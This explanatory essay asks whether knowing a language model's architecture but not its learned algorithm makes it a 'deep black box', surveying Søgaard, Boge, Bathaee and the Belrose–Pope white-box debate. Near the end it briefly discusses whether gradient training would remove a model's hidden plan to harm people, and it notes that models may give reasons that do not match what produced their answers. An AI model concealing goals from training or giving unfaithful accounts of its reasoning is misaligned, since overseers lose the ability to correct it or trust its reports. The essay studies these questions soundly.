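# Whether knowing a model's architecture but not its reasoning makes it a deep black box

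## What is known about a neural network and what is not

A neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another by multiplying, adding and applying a few other simple operations in successive layers. Its designers choose the operations and their order, but an automatic procedure called training uses examples to set the numbers it multiplies by. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, process text this way and contain billions of these numbers. Their developers can describe a model's design without being able to say how it reached a given answer.

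For that reason people call these systems black boxes, and occasionally deep black boxes. The complaint sounds odd coming from the people who built them. In *Interpreting opacity*, a conference talk, the philosopher McNeill (2022) said that engineers know everything that goes on in a network, tend to know the data that went into it, and know their own design decisions, yet leading designers call their systems in some sense inexplicable. Some writers, including Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, conclude that the complaint is a mistake. But "knowing how a network works" can mean at least four things, and much of the oddity comes from confusing them.

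### Four things a person may know

The architecture is the network's design, fixed before training: its layers, how they connect and the operations they perform. Scientific American's *How AI Knows Things No One Told It* reported in 2023 that the code for a large language model's architecture fills just a few screens.

The training procedure sets the network's numbers. It needs examples, a measure of how wrong the network's output is (the loss), and a rule for changing the numbers so that the loss falls. For a language model, the loss on one example is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the word that came next in the text. If p rises from 0.25 to 0.5, the loss falls from about 1.39 to about 0.69. Gradient descent, the usual rule, calculates how a slight increase in each number would change the loss, moves each number a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and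 repeats this over an enormous body of text. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, find nothing mysterious in this procedure and note that students in a first machine-learning class often have to write the central part themselves.

A network's weights, or parameters, are the numbers set by training, and anyone who has the file can read all of them. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) grants that deep networks are fully transparent in this mathematical sense, which Duede and Davey call "numerically trivial". But the numbers have no labels. A programmer's variable has a name such as "last_character_typed", whereas *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (Marcus, 2018) points out that the parts of a network can be identified only by their position, such as a particular unit in a particular layer. Labelling each weight would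 not help much because, according to *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019), many networks represent abstract properties that do not map neatly onto individual values.

The learned algorithm is the procedure by which a trained network turns inputs into outputs, described in steps that a person can follow. Nobody writes it, because the training examples specify only what the last layer must produce, not what each earlier layer should do. *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of the 2016 textbook by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, gives this as the reason those earlier layers are called "hidden". When people say that a network's reasoning is unknown, they mean that nobody knows this algorithm. "Reasoning" here means the internal steps that cause an output and does not imply that the network thinks as people do.

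Many people lack more than the model's algorithm. OpenAI had not disclosed the design of GPT-4 when Scientific American wrote, and Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) note in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that many leading companies keep their training data and weights private. The interesting case is a company's own engineers, who have the architecture, the training procedure and the weights but still do not know the algorithm.

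### How a transformer produces the next word

Modern large language models share an architecture called the transformer. Leaving out a good deal of detail, and following the account that Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give, it works like this:

1. The program cuts the text into tokens, which may be words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. One common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces them with the identifiers 359, 71 and 66291.
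2. For each token it looks up a vector, which is a list of numbers. Training sets these vectors along with everything else.
3. The vectors pass through a stack of blocks. In each block an attention layer mixes into every token's vector some information from the tokens before it. The vector for "bat" might start out with features of both animals and sports, and lose the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier. A feed-forward layer then transforms each vector separately.
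4. A last layer turns the final vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities: a token with score s gets e^s divided by the sum of e^s over all tokens.
5. The program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again.

The intermediate numbers a network computes are its activations. They change with every input, while the weights stay fixed, and whoever runs the model can record both. So none of the causes of an output are hidden from the model's developers. Gyges writes in *Do we understand how neural networks work?* that when a model writes a poem, each word depends on every word of the request, the earlier words of the poem, a small random factor, and the exact values of the weights. That list of causes is complete, but it doesn't help explain why a poem about bees mentions clover.

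Developers first pre-train a transformer, with no particular task in view, to predict the next token across vast quantities of text, much of it from the internet. They then fine-tune it to follow instructions, to give answers that human raters prefer and, in what the industry calls reasoning models, to write out intermediate text, known as the chain of thought, before the answer. The network generates this text token by token, like the rest of its output, and uses it as input for later tokens, but this does not establish whether the text correctly describes the network's internal procedure.

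### One architecture, several algorithms

A network small enough to work out on paper shows how much an architecture leaves unspecified. This one has two inputs, x1 and x2, and two hidden units. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant, and replaces any negative result with 0, an operation written max(0, z). The output y is a weighted sum of the two hidden values, h1 and h2. This description covers the entire architecture but leaves eight numbers for training to set: two weights and a constant for each hidden unit, and two weights for the output.

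Let the inputs be 0 or 1, and let the task be to output 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The task is a classic because a purely linear model, with no hidden units, fails at it: the best such a model can do, as *Deep Feedforward Networks* works out, is to output 0.5 whatever the input. With hidden units the chapter offers this solution:

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)
h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)
y = h1 − 2h2

Here h1 counts the inputs that are 1, and h2 is 1 only if both inputs are 1. Since h1 − h2 is 1 whenever at least one input is 1, the output is "at least one" minus "both". Changing only the two output weights, so that y = h2, leaves the architecture the same but makes the network compute a different function, "both inputs are 1".

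One can also keep the function and change the route:

h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)
h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)
y = h1 + h2

This time h1 detects "the first without the second", h2 detects "the second without the first", and the output adds them. The two routes match two textbook ways of writing the same logical condition, "A or B, and not both" and "A and not B, or B and not A". Both appear in O'Reilly's *Exercise Solutions*.

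| x1, x2 | "At least one" minus "both": h1, h2, y | "First only" plus "second only": h1, h2, y |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0, **0** | 0, 0, **0** |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0, **1** | 1, 0, **1** |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0, **1** | 0, 1, **1** |
| 1, 1 | 2, 1, **0** | 0, 0, **0** |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0, **1** | 0, 0, **0** |

A tester who looked only at the outputs for zeros and ones could not tell the two networks apart, but their outputs differ at (0.5, 0.5). Someone who knew the learned algorithms could have predicted this, because the second network measures the difference between its inputs, which is zero at that point. Knowing the architecture and the perfect score on all four test cases would not have been enough.

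Training might produce either algorithm. *Deep Feedforward Networks* notes that gradient descent could find other equivalent solutions, depending on its starting values, and that in practice it would not usually find one with tidy whole numbers. So trained networks with the same architecture can also differ in algorithm, and even one this small would take some effort to understand.

### The missing level

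The neuroscientist David Marr argued in a 1982 book that a full understanding of any information-processing system has three levels. The computational level concerns what problem the system solves, and why. The algorithmic level concerns how it represents information and what steps it takes. The implementation level concerns what physically carries out those steps, such as neurons, wheels or chips. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the levels with a cash register. The machine adds numbers. It might do so in decimal, binary or Roman numerals, and in decimal it would add the last digits first and carry. Either mechanical parts or silicon could carry out those steps. Someone who knew that the machine adds, and who had its wiring diagram, would still have to work out which number system it uses.

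In the two-unit network, "exactly one input is 1" belongs to the computational level, the two routes to the algorithmic level, and the eight numbers and the chip that multiplies by them to the implementation level. Keller and Eisenmann find that the implementation level of a large language model is well understood, because logic gates follow simple rules and the software specifies every matrix multiplication. The computational level also seems to be understood, since developers wrote down the training objective. The gap is at the algorithmic level. Ku and colleagues contrast language models with older AI systems, whose programmers supplied explicit rules. A language model's algorithms and representations take shape during training, and they need not be in any one identifiable place in the network.

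The top level is a little less secure than it looks. Developers set the task, "predict the next token", but it does not follow that they know which function the network computes on inputs unlike its training data. This is the (0.5, 0.5) problem again. Keller and Eisenmann stress that models keep showing capabilities that nobody predicted from the objective, the data and the architecture together.

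Still, knowing a model's training objective helps predict its behavior. McCoy and others inferred from next-token prediction alone that models should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even in tasks where commonness ought not to matter. Ku and colleagues report that when McCoy and others asked GPT-4, a 2023 model, to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29. When it had to decode a simple cipher, its accuracy was 51% if the hidden message was a likely sentence and 13% if it was an unlikely string of words. These percentages are out of date, because models have improved enormously since then (Keller and Eisenmann cite gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad). The inference is still a fair example of knowledge about a model that involves no knowledge of its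 algorithm.

Not knowing a computation's algorithm is also a different problem from having a computation too long to check. In 1977 Appel and Haken published a computer proof that four colours suffice for any map. Their program took more than a month to work through 1,834 graphs, and no mathematician can follow the result line by line. Yet Duede and Davey point out that Appel and Haken understood exactly what the program was doing throughout, because it checked each graph as they would have. Duede and Davey then imagine a neural network that was trained on other graphs, has never yet been wrong, and passes the same 1,834 in a minute. An observer might be able to say which graph the network was processing at any moment, but not how it was evaluating that graph.

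In the earlier paper, Duede draws the stronger conclusion that one cannot know which algorithm a deep network implements, because the algorithm develops during training. This does not seem to follow. If gradient descent had produced the two-unit network above, a patient reader could still have recovered its algorithm from the eight numbers. Nobody knows the algorithm beforehand because it develops during training, but whether anyone can work it out afterwards must depend on something else, such as the network's size or the tools researchers have.

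### What "deep black box" can mean

"Black box" is a loose term. According to *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations* (2026), Frank Pasquale, who popularised it for algorithms in 2015, meant a system whose inputs and outputs people can observe without being able to tell how one becomes the other. That description fits two different situations. In one, somebody has the explanation but others cannot get it. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity and AI*, calls this shallow opacity and gives the example of a bank that rejects a credit application and will say only that "the system has decided". In the other, the workings are open to inspection but nobody understands them. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) mentions a tool that courts use to estimate the likelihood of reoffending, which is a black box of one type but, going by its documentation, not of another.

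"Deep" also has two largely unrelated meanings. In "deep learning" it refers to layers. A network that computes f3(f2(f1(x))) chains three functions together, and *Deep Feedforward Networks* calls the length of this chain the network's depth. Müller's rule of thumb is that a network is deep if it has more than one hidden layer. A network can be deep in this sense without being opaque. For example, a network with fifty layers that each pass on their input unchanged would be easy to understand. In "deep black box", "deep" suggests instead that the box is very opaque, or opaque at every level.

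The phrase "deep black box" has no settled definition. The nearest defined term is Müller's "deep opacity", which he reserves for opacity that even an expert cannot possibly remove. His examples, however, concern what a body of data might one day reveal about a person, given future methods or a second dataset to combine it with. He classes the inner workings of neural networks as "standard" opacity. He is not entirely consistent about how severe standard opacity is, writing that it concerns what experts can know even after research, but shortly afterwards allowing for opacity that an expert analyst can overcome.

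Three readings of "deep black box" are worth keeping apart:

- On the gap reading, it is a system whose design people know and whose reasoning they do not.
- On the degree reading, it is a system whose reasoning is harder to understand than that of smaller or simpler networks.
- On the permanence reading, it is a system whose reasoning people could never come to understand.

On the gap reading, a model is a deep black box by definition if its architecture is known but its reasoning is not, so the only remaining dispute is how much of the reasoning is unknown. The gap can also close. The two-unit network was a deep black box in this sense until somebody worked through its eight numbers, and it was never one in either of the other senses. The degree reading requires comparing networks, and a large model could be a deeper black box than a small one even if researchers eventually understood both.

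The permanence reading requires much more: an argument about the limits of explanation. Present failures cannot establish it, because researchers who cannot explain a network today might succeed next year. Gyges sketches such an argument. If a system were so well optimised that nothing in it was redundant, the only correct explanation would be the whole system, and a large system of that kind would be too big for anyone to understand. The argument depends on whether real networks have so little redundancy, which researchers would have to find out by looking inside them.

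## The view that large networks are deeper black boxes

The simplest argument for this view is that a large network has too many parts for anyone to keep track of. A reader can keep track of all eight numbers in the two-unit network. *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* (Søgaard, 2024) puts modern language models at tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. Reading just one billion of them, at one per second without stopping, would take almost 32 years. If having too many parts to track makes a network opaque, then ChatGPT is a deeper black box than a small network on the degree reading, regardless of what researchers later learn about either.

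### Opaque to whom

Most of this literature starts from definitions of opacity in computer simulations, such as weather models. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know, at that time, every element of the process that is relevant to knowledge. The process is *essentially* epistemically opaque to the person if their nature makes it impossible for them to know all of these elements.

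Both definitions refer to a knower, X. A weather simulation may be opaque to a minister but less so to the person who wrote the code, and it may be essentially opaque to every human being but not to some other kind of knower. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, stresses that even essential opacity is not a fixed property of the process and lasts only as long as the knower has no realistic way around the limits that cause it. Facchini and Termine, however, describe a "received view" among researchers on explainable AI that opacity is intrinsic to a system and a by-product of its complexity. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity in machine learning does not arise from anyone's limitations. But the argument from size needs a knower, because a billion numbers are too many only for someone who can attend to a few at a time.

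Large language models easily meet Humphreys's definition. In *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, Schliesser (2026) writes that neither users nor engineers can survey the steps behind a model's output in real time, and he doubts that they could always do so afterwards. This is the gap reading, and Schliesser does not claim that the gap is permanent. He told a commenter that he would not rule out developments that make the steps easier to audit.

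But a process can easily meet the definition for the wrong reason. Appel and Haken understood what their map-colouring program was doing, yet it meets the definition merely because it is too long to check. Much depends on which elements count as "relevant", and Humphreys says this will vary with the kind of process. If every multiplication in a language model is relevant, the model will stay opaque to people even after somebody has worked out its algorithm. But if only the steps of the algorithm are relevant, the length of the computation doesn't by itself make the model opaque.

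Humphreys says that no human or group of humans can follow most simulations, but he is explicit that he means in practice, so "essentially opaque" does not mean permanently opaque. He also allows that new mathematics could remove the opacity, if it gave scientists a direct solution to equations they can now solve only step by step on a computer. For example, adding up the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 takes 999,999 additions, too many for anyone to check by hand, but the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the total, 500,000,500,000, in one line. The formula helps without improving anyone's memory, because it is a shorter way to describe the result. Whether large networks have a shorter description matters a great deal for the argument from size.

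### Søgaard's two kinds of opacity

Søgaard, who works at the University of Copenhagen's Center for Philosophy of AI, gives the most careful version of that argument. He asks which properties of a neural network are enough to make it opaque, and he separates two things that people might be unable to explain:

- A network is inference-opaque if experts cannot, upon inspection, say why in general it gives output y for input x.
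- A network is training-opaque if experts cannot, upon inspection, say how in general its training data produced its parameters.

His analogy is a doctor explaining a cancer diagnosis. She might use evidence from the patient's own case, such as a patch on the X-ray that looks like a tumour. Or she might refer to the cases she learned from and say that the patient's symptoms match those of earlier patients who had cancer. Both kinds of opacity concern the algorithm, while the philosopher Creel's scheme also covers the software and the hardware.

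To test whether a property makes networks opaque, Søgaard adds it to a model that everyone regards as transparent and asks whether the result is opaque. He rejects the more obvious test, which is to remove the property from networks and see whether they become transparent, because opacity may have several sources. If a book is hard to read because of both its topic and its long sentences, shortening the sentences will not make it easy.

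He starts from two transparent models. The first is a small decision tree, a nest of if-then questions. One of his examples sorts coloured objects. If the object is red, the tree answers 1 for a cylinder and 0 for a box, and if it is blue, the answers are reversed. This is the "exactly one" task again, because the answer is 1 when the object is red or a box but not both.

The other is a small Naive Bayes classifier, which multiplies probabilities. Suppose that half the film reviews on a website are positive. The word "superb" occurs in 20% of the positive reviews and 5% of the negative ones, and "dull" occurs in 5% of the positive reviews and 10% of the negative ones. A review that contains both words scores 0.5 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.005 for "positive" and 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.0025 for "negative", so the classifier labels it positive, with odds of two to one. Anyone can follow this calculation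 and could have obtained the percentages by counting the reviews that contain each word.

Søgaard tests five properties that nearly all deep networks share and that other writers have blamed for their opacity.

| Property | What it means | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Very many parameters | Yes | No |
| Continuity | Calculates with continuous values instead of discrete symbols | No | No |
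| Nonlinearity | Output is not just a weighted sum of the inputs | No | No |
| Instrumentality | Has internal parts to which nobody has assigned a meaning | No | No |
| Incrementality | Learns from small batches of data, one after another | No | Yes, unless the order cannot affect the result |

### Why size, and why not the rest

To test the effect of size, Søgaard imagines a Naive Bayes classifier with a million or a billion parameters. He expects that many machine-learning researchers would still call it transparent, since each probability can be understood separately and someone could check them one by one until they found the important ones. He answers that there may be no small set of important ones. A 50-word positive review might contain four positive words and two negative ones, and a 100-word review eight and four. "These eight words outweigh those four" is a crude but usable explanation.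 As the reviews get longer, the list of important words becomes too long for anyone to hold in mind. A decision tree with a million nested questions would be too long to follow for the same reason.

However, size does not make these models training-opaque. Even in a very large Naive Bayes classifier, each parameter is a percentage that somebody could recalculate from the data.

Continuity and nonlinearity, two of the other properties, cannot be enough to make a model opaque, because transparent models have them too. Naive Bayes calculates with continuous probabilities, and decision trees are nonlinear. Søgaard adds that the most common nonlinear operation in neural networks works like a simple tax system, with one rule below a threshold and another above it, and he chains two such rules together. The first turns x into 3x + 4 if x is above 30, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The second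 turns that result, f, into 4f + 3 if f is above 15, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. With a little patience, one can work out that the chain returns x up to 15, 4x + 3 above 15 and up to 30, and 12x + 19 above 30.

The instrumentality objection is that a hidden unit has no inherent meaning. Søgaard compares such units to quantities like mass, which is shorthand for volume times density. A small decision tree that branched on mass would be perfectly clear. He again blames size for the opacity of a hidden unit that combines thousands of inputs.

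Incrementality, by contrast, concerns how the parameters came about, so it cannot affect inference-opacity. Training starts from random numbers, and by an extremely unlikely chance those numbers could be identical to those another network reached after long training. The two networks would be equally hard to understand, although only one had been trained on any data.

The order of training examples matters for training-opacity. Suppose a network has a single weight that starts at 0, and each training example moves the weight halfway to its target. If the targets are 1 and then 0, the weight goes to 0.5 and then to 0.25. If they are 0 and then 1, it stays at 0 and then goes to 0.5. The same two examples produce different networks, and nobody who saw only the examples and the final weight could say how one led to the other. A counting method would give an average of 0.5 in either order. Some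 incremental methods also guarantee the same result in any order, so Søgaard makes an exception for them.

An obvious objection is that he tests the properties one at a time, while a deep network has all of them at once. He replies that not every deep network does, since some have no nonlinear operations and others use only two-valued parameters. He also points to other learning methods that are instrumental and incremental, such as online random forests (collections of decision trees that grow as data arrive), whose small versions are easy to understand. He says he has found no small, inference-opaque model in the literature, so he proposes what he calls a bold hypothesis, that no small models are inference-opaque. He admits he cannot prove that size is the only source of this opacity. Some tiny networks remain unexplained, which counts against the hypothesis.

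The hypothesis risks becoming impossible to refute. Whenever a chain of nonlinear operations or a hidden unit is hard to follow, Søgaard attributes the difficulty to size, saying that the chain is too long or the unit combines too much. That may be right, but "small" then needs a definition that does not depend on whether people understand the model, because otherwise any opaque model could count as too big.

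### What follows for ChatGPT

If Søgaard is right, ChatGPT is inference-opaque because of its size, not because of anything special about the transformer design. A decision tree of comparable size would be just as opaque. Søgaard notes that researchers can generally translate neural networks into decision trees, but this would not help a reader who then had to trace a path through the tree. For the same reason, he expects little from attempts to make networks transparent by making them linear or restricting them to discrete values.

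Networks rank differently by training-opacity. Even a network with two parameters can be training-opaque if it learned from randomly ordered batches and nobody recorded the order. So although ChatGPT is a deeper black box than this tiny network when it comes to why it gives its answers, the origin of the parameters is opaque in both.

The tiny network's opacity is rather shallow, though, because it comes from a missing record. A developer who had saved the random starting values and the order of the data could run the training again and watch every change. Søgaard agrees that training-opacity disappears when the history is available. For a large language model, this history would be far bigger than the model, and he expects it to be much harder to summarise. So although size does not cause training-opacity on his account, it makes having the history much less useful as a remedy.

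His definition of inference-opacity also doesn't allow for degrees, since experts either can or cannot say why the network gives its outputs. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026) adopt his distinction in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* and say that inference-opacity arises when the number of parameters exceeds human short-term memory. Taken literally, that sets the threshold at a handful of items, and the eight numbers of the two-unit network may already exceed it. A network with a million parameters and one with a hundred billion are both far over the threshold, and nothing in the definition makes the bigger one a *deeper* black box.

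Søgaard does have the materials for a measure of degree, in his account of how to reduce opacity. He compares explaining a network to summarising *The Lord of the Rings*. A one-page summary has to leave things out, and a half-page summary has to leave out more. Likewise, anyone who replaces a network with a simpler model has to balance two costs, which one can write as

total cost = (disagreement with the original network) + λ × (size of the simpler model),

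where λ sets how much weight to give to brevity. One network would then be a deeper black box than another if, for a summary that a person can take in, more of the truth about it has to go. This would support the degree reading properly. It would also mean that the number of parameters is no longer what measures depth.

### When a short description exists

Counting parameters can mislead, because a large system may have a short description. The fifty-layer network that passes on its input unchanged can have any number of parameters, and "it returns its input" still explains every output. Humphreys quotes the physicist Weinberg on a computer that tracks every molecule in a glass of water. It would produce a mountain of tape in which nobody could recognise the turbulence or the temperature. Weinberg uses the example to argue that a complete record of the parts does not amount to understanding.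 But physicists can still understand the water despite its astronomical number of parts, because they have the concept of temperature.

Søgaard partly concedes this when he grants that a huge model may have a "sparse" solution, in which a few variables determine nearly all of the output. His argument about ever longer film reviews assumes that no such solution exists, so it supports a narrower claim than that size alone makes a model opaque. A large model is inference-opaque when no description of it is both accurate enough and short enough for a person to follow. The parameter count only sets an upper limit on how long an accurate description needs to be, since the network is an exact description of itself. This is compatible with Greif's view that an opaque algorithm becomes more transparent if people can reduce its complexity or find a way to model it.

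Researchers have to find out by trying how far large networks can be simplified. Søgaard cites work in which they removed 19 out of every 20 parameters with only a small loss of performance, and other work in which they trained small networks to imitate large ones. He is right that this is not enough for understanding, since a network with a hundred billion parameters would still have five billion after such a cut. Still, the results show that the number of parameters can greatly overstate how much there is to explain. However, temperature works as a summary of water partly because the molecules are interchangeable, whereas training has adjusted each of a network's parameters separately. If most of those adjustments matter, every short account of the network will leave out something important.

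The phrase "upon inspection" is also a problem. If it means reading the weights unaided, almost no useful network is transparent, so it is unsurprising that large ones aren't. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, agrees that nobody can see how a language model works simply by looking inside it. But she argues that such models can have "tacit knowledge", meaning rules that are not written down anywhere in the system but describe structures that actually guide its behavior. An observer cannot read these rules off but may still identify them through extensive interpretive work with suitable tools. As evidence, which she calls preliminary, she describes experiments from 2022 in which Meng and others found where a model represented a fact, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, and changed it. A model edited to place the tower in Berlin would then mention the Brandenburg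 Gate when asked about the walk there.

If inspection includes this sort of work, Søgaard's appeal to short-term memory does not settle the question. Biologists cannot hold a cell in short-term memory either, but they explain parts of it with the help of instruments, notes and colleagues. Other things being equal, a large network will probably still take more work to explain than a small one, which is enough to support the degree reading. The argument does not support the permanence reading, and Søgaard does not claim that it does. He treats inference-opacity as something to reduce by finding better summaries.

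### Not knowing what a network has learned

The philosopher Boge instead distinguishes how-opacity, which concerns the way a network changes in response to data, from what-opacity, which concerns what it has learned from them. Greif describes the contrast a little more broadly, as one between having no insight into how a model operates and having none into what it represents. Boge thinks that how-opacity is much like the opacity of a complicated simulation, but that what-opacity is special to deep learning. People who build a simulation begin with concepts of the thing they are simulating, whereas people who train a network begin with data, and the network may come to depend on a pattern for which nobody has a concept.

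His main example comes from particle physics. Baldi and others (2014) trained networks and other learning methods to pick out interesting collisions in simulated data. The methods received either basic measurements alone, such as a particle's sideways momentum, or those measurements plus quantities physicists calculate from them, such as the mass of a particle that had decayed before it reached the detector. The other methods did much worse without the calculated quantities. The deep network beat them on the basic measurements alone and improved only modestly when the calculated quantities were added, so training had apparently produced an equivalent of the physicists' calculations inside the network.

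Boge argues that what-opacity is an independent problem because researchers can reduce it without studying how the network learns. Chang and others (2018) removed information about one physical quantity at a time from a network's data and observed how its performance changed. For one kind of hypothetical particle, the network could no longer detect it once they removed the mass. For another, the network kept some ability until they also removed a quantity related to the particles' angles. They learned what the network had relied on without examining its weights.

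Søgaard objects to the claim that what-opacity is unique to deep learning, since other methods, including support vector machines and large combinations of simpler models, are also commonly called inference-opaque. If Boge is right that only deep networks are what-opaque, then what-opacity must differ subtly from inference-opacity, and Søgaard does not try to say how. The physics examples are also awkward for Boge, because in both, researchers found out what the network had learned. He attributes this to their working with well-understood data and already knowing which quantities to look for. He worries most about a network that learns without labels, in a field where theory gives little guidance, and makes a discovery that nobody can understand without radically new concepts. Even then, he does not say that scientists are bound to fail.

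This is a version of the gap reading in which the missing knowledge is what the network has learned about the world. It supports the degree reading less than one might expect, because Boge connects complexity with how-opacity, while a network's what-opacity depends on whether people have the concepts it requires, which need not depend on its size. Language models are pre-trained on text that nobody has labelled with concepts, which is close to the situation that worries Boge. But their inputs and outputs are in human language, so researchers at least have a large stock of concepts to try.

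### Strong and weak black boxes

In *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, the lawyer Bathaee (2018) asks whether courts can apply their tests of intent and causation to decisions made with AI. Bathaee gives two reasons why machine-learning systems are black boxes. Deep networks spread their information over thousands of artificial neurons, which makes them too complex to follow. Support vector machines, which don't have a deep stack of layers, find geometric patterns in spaces with many dimensions, and people cannot picture more than three or four. So for Bathaee, as for Søgaard, a system can be opaque without being "deep" in the sense of having many layers.

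He also distinguishes strong from weak black boxes, a difference Nalbandian (2022) summarises in *An eye for an ‘I’*, an article on AI in migration and asylum. With a strong black box, people cannot tell how the system reached its output, what it prioritised, or how it ranked the variables. A weak black box is also opaque, but people can probe it to recover the ranking and then speculate, to a limited extent, about how it reached the decision.

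The distinction allows for degrees, so it fits the degree reading better than Søgaard's definitions do. But the degrees depend on what people can currently learn by probing a system, and a strong black box will become a weak one if somebody invents a better probe. Bathaee does write that it may be impossible to understand how a trained system reaches its decisions, and he suspects that future systems will be more complex. This suggests the permanence reading, but he gives no argument that would establish it. The inability to picture many dimensions is certainly permanent, but people can understand things they cannot picture, such as taking the average of a thousand numbers, which is a function in a thousand dimensions.

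A ranking of variables can also leave most of a model's reasoning unknown. Switching inputs on and off in the two algorithms for the "exactly one" task would give the same ranking for both, with the two inputs mattering equally, so it would not show which algorithm was at work. Researchers can probe a language model in a similar way, by deleting words from a request and watching the answer change. On Nalbandian's summary, that might be enough to make the model a weak black box, even though the researchers would know which words mattered but not what the network did with them.

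### Compared with people

Søgaard argues that opacity matters in practice only where there is a more transparent alternative, and the usual alternative to a network is a person. He imagines a doctor, Mary, whose patients with sleep apnoea have all, by coincidence, had bushy eyebrows. When Eric comes in with breathing trouble and bushy eyebrows, she diagnoses sleep apnoea. Eric noticed her looking at his eyebrows and suspects that they decided the diagnosis. Mary may not know whether they did, since introspection is unreliable, and she may no longer remember the patients from whom she learned the association. To settle the question, one would have to read her mind and, to find out how she learned the association, have a recording of her life.

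Every step between a network's input and output is explicit, and its owners could in theory print them all out. The network's inference is too complex to follow, but a person's is inaccessible as well as too complex. Søgaard concludes that networks are more transparent than people. Hatherley and colleagues make a related point about medicine, where experts' explanations of their judgments often do not match the process that produced them, and others rely on those explanations anyway.

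The comparison doesn't show whether large networks are more opaque than small ones. It may also overstate how transparent networks are compared with people, because examining the mechanism is only one way to find out why someone did something. Bathaee observes that people can be interviewed and cross-examined, that they leave e-mails and memos, and that courts have long experience of how people usually behave. Eric's lawyer could ask for Mary's notes and her record with patients with thin eyebrows. Bathaee also wrote, in 2018, that a black-box program cannot communicate its reasons. ChatGPT now gives reasons whenever a user asks, but they may not match what produced the answer, and the same is true of Mary's reasons.

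## The view that neural networks are white boxes

Søgaard calls large networks opaque even though he thinks they are more transparent than people. Other writers deny that neural networks are black boxes at all, for largely unrelated reasons. Some point out that developers can read and change every number in a network, while others point out that researchers already know the mathematics of deep learning. A more cautious argument is that although nobody can explain a trained network's steps, this may not be a failure, because there may be no short explanation to find.

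### Reading and changing every weight

Belrose (2023) made the argument from access in *AI pause will likely backfire*. She opposed a government halt to AI research partly because she thinks developers have unusually good means of correcting a network's behavior. She calls networks white boxes in the sense that people have "full read-write access" to their internals. Nobody has such access to a brain. Scanners detect only coarse traces of its activity, implanted electrodes reach a tiny fraction of its 86 billion neurons, and nobody has mapped its 100 trillion synapses or recorded their strengths. Parents therefore have to rely on role models, rewards and punishments to shape a child's behavior, with mixed results. A developer can calculate how every weight in a network should change to correct its behavior, and then make those changes.

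The two-unit network shows that this takes no understanding. In the version with y = h1 − 2h2, suppose a developer wants the output to be 1 instead of 0 when both inputs are 1, which makes h1 = 2 and h2 = 1. If the loss is (y − 1)² and only the two output weights may change, the gradient is −4 for the first weight and −2 for the second. Moving each weight by a tenth of its gradient, in the direction that lowers the loss, changes the weights from 1 and −2 to 1.4 and −1.8. The output is now 1.4 × 2 − 1.8 × 1 = 1, and none of these steps required knowing what h1 and h2 stand for.

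However, the output for a single 1 has also changed, from 1 to 1.4. Someone who knew the algorithm would have halved the weight on "both", which gives y = h1 − h2 and the right answer in all four cases. Gradient descent would also get all four cases right if the developer trained on them together, but nobody can list all the inputs a language model might receive.

Belrose also argues that gradient descent is almost impossible to trick. If a model were secretly planning to kill people, the plan would be part of the gradient calculation, and training would almost surely make it less likely. But the gradient reflects only what affects the loss on the training examples. Both algorithms for "exactly one" have zero loss on the four cases, so gradient descent would leave both unchanged, even though their outputs differ at (0.5, 0.5). Belrose adds that gradient descent tends to favour the simplest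 solution that performs well. That may be true, but it is an empirical claim about training and does not follow from having access to the network.

Critics of Belrose, who led interpretability research at the group EleutherAI, objected most to the statement that people can analyse and manipulate neural networks "at essentially no cost". One replied that a trained model is like a program with a billion unlabelled parameters and no documentation, and that researchers spend months working out tiny parts of old models. Belrose answered that running a gradient-based optimiser costs almost nothing, and that this was enough for her purposes. The critic then gave two examples to show that being easy to change is different from being easy to understand. A black box with many knobs on the outside is still a black box, while an old thermostat with a broken dial cannot be adjusted, but anyone can understand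 it after half a minute's explanation.

Labels alone would not supply the missing documentation. *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* points out that a part of a model labelled "tree" may not reliably represent trees, so somebody would still have to check it, just as they would an unlabelled neuron.

Belrose and Quintin Pope repeated the white-box claim in a later essay, "AI is easy to control". *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* objected that there is a huge gap between having the weights and understanding how the model works. Pope replied that this missed the point, which was that optimisation with access to the weights controls a system better than optimisation without it, even if the person running the optimiser has no idea how the system works inside. His claim is compatible with the model being a deep black box on the gap reading.

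Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, had argued with Belrose about the terms a couple of months earlier. He concluded that different fields use them differently and that everyone should stop using them in this debate. He instead offered two statements he hoped all sides could accept. The first is that a satisfying explanation of why a language model reliably outputs "apple" and not "banana" might take decades of work, whereas the designers of an aeroplane that pitches left in thin air could probably explain why fairly quickly. The second is that anyone training a language model can view all its weights and activations and perform gradient descent on the weights, which nobody can do even with a mouse brain.

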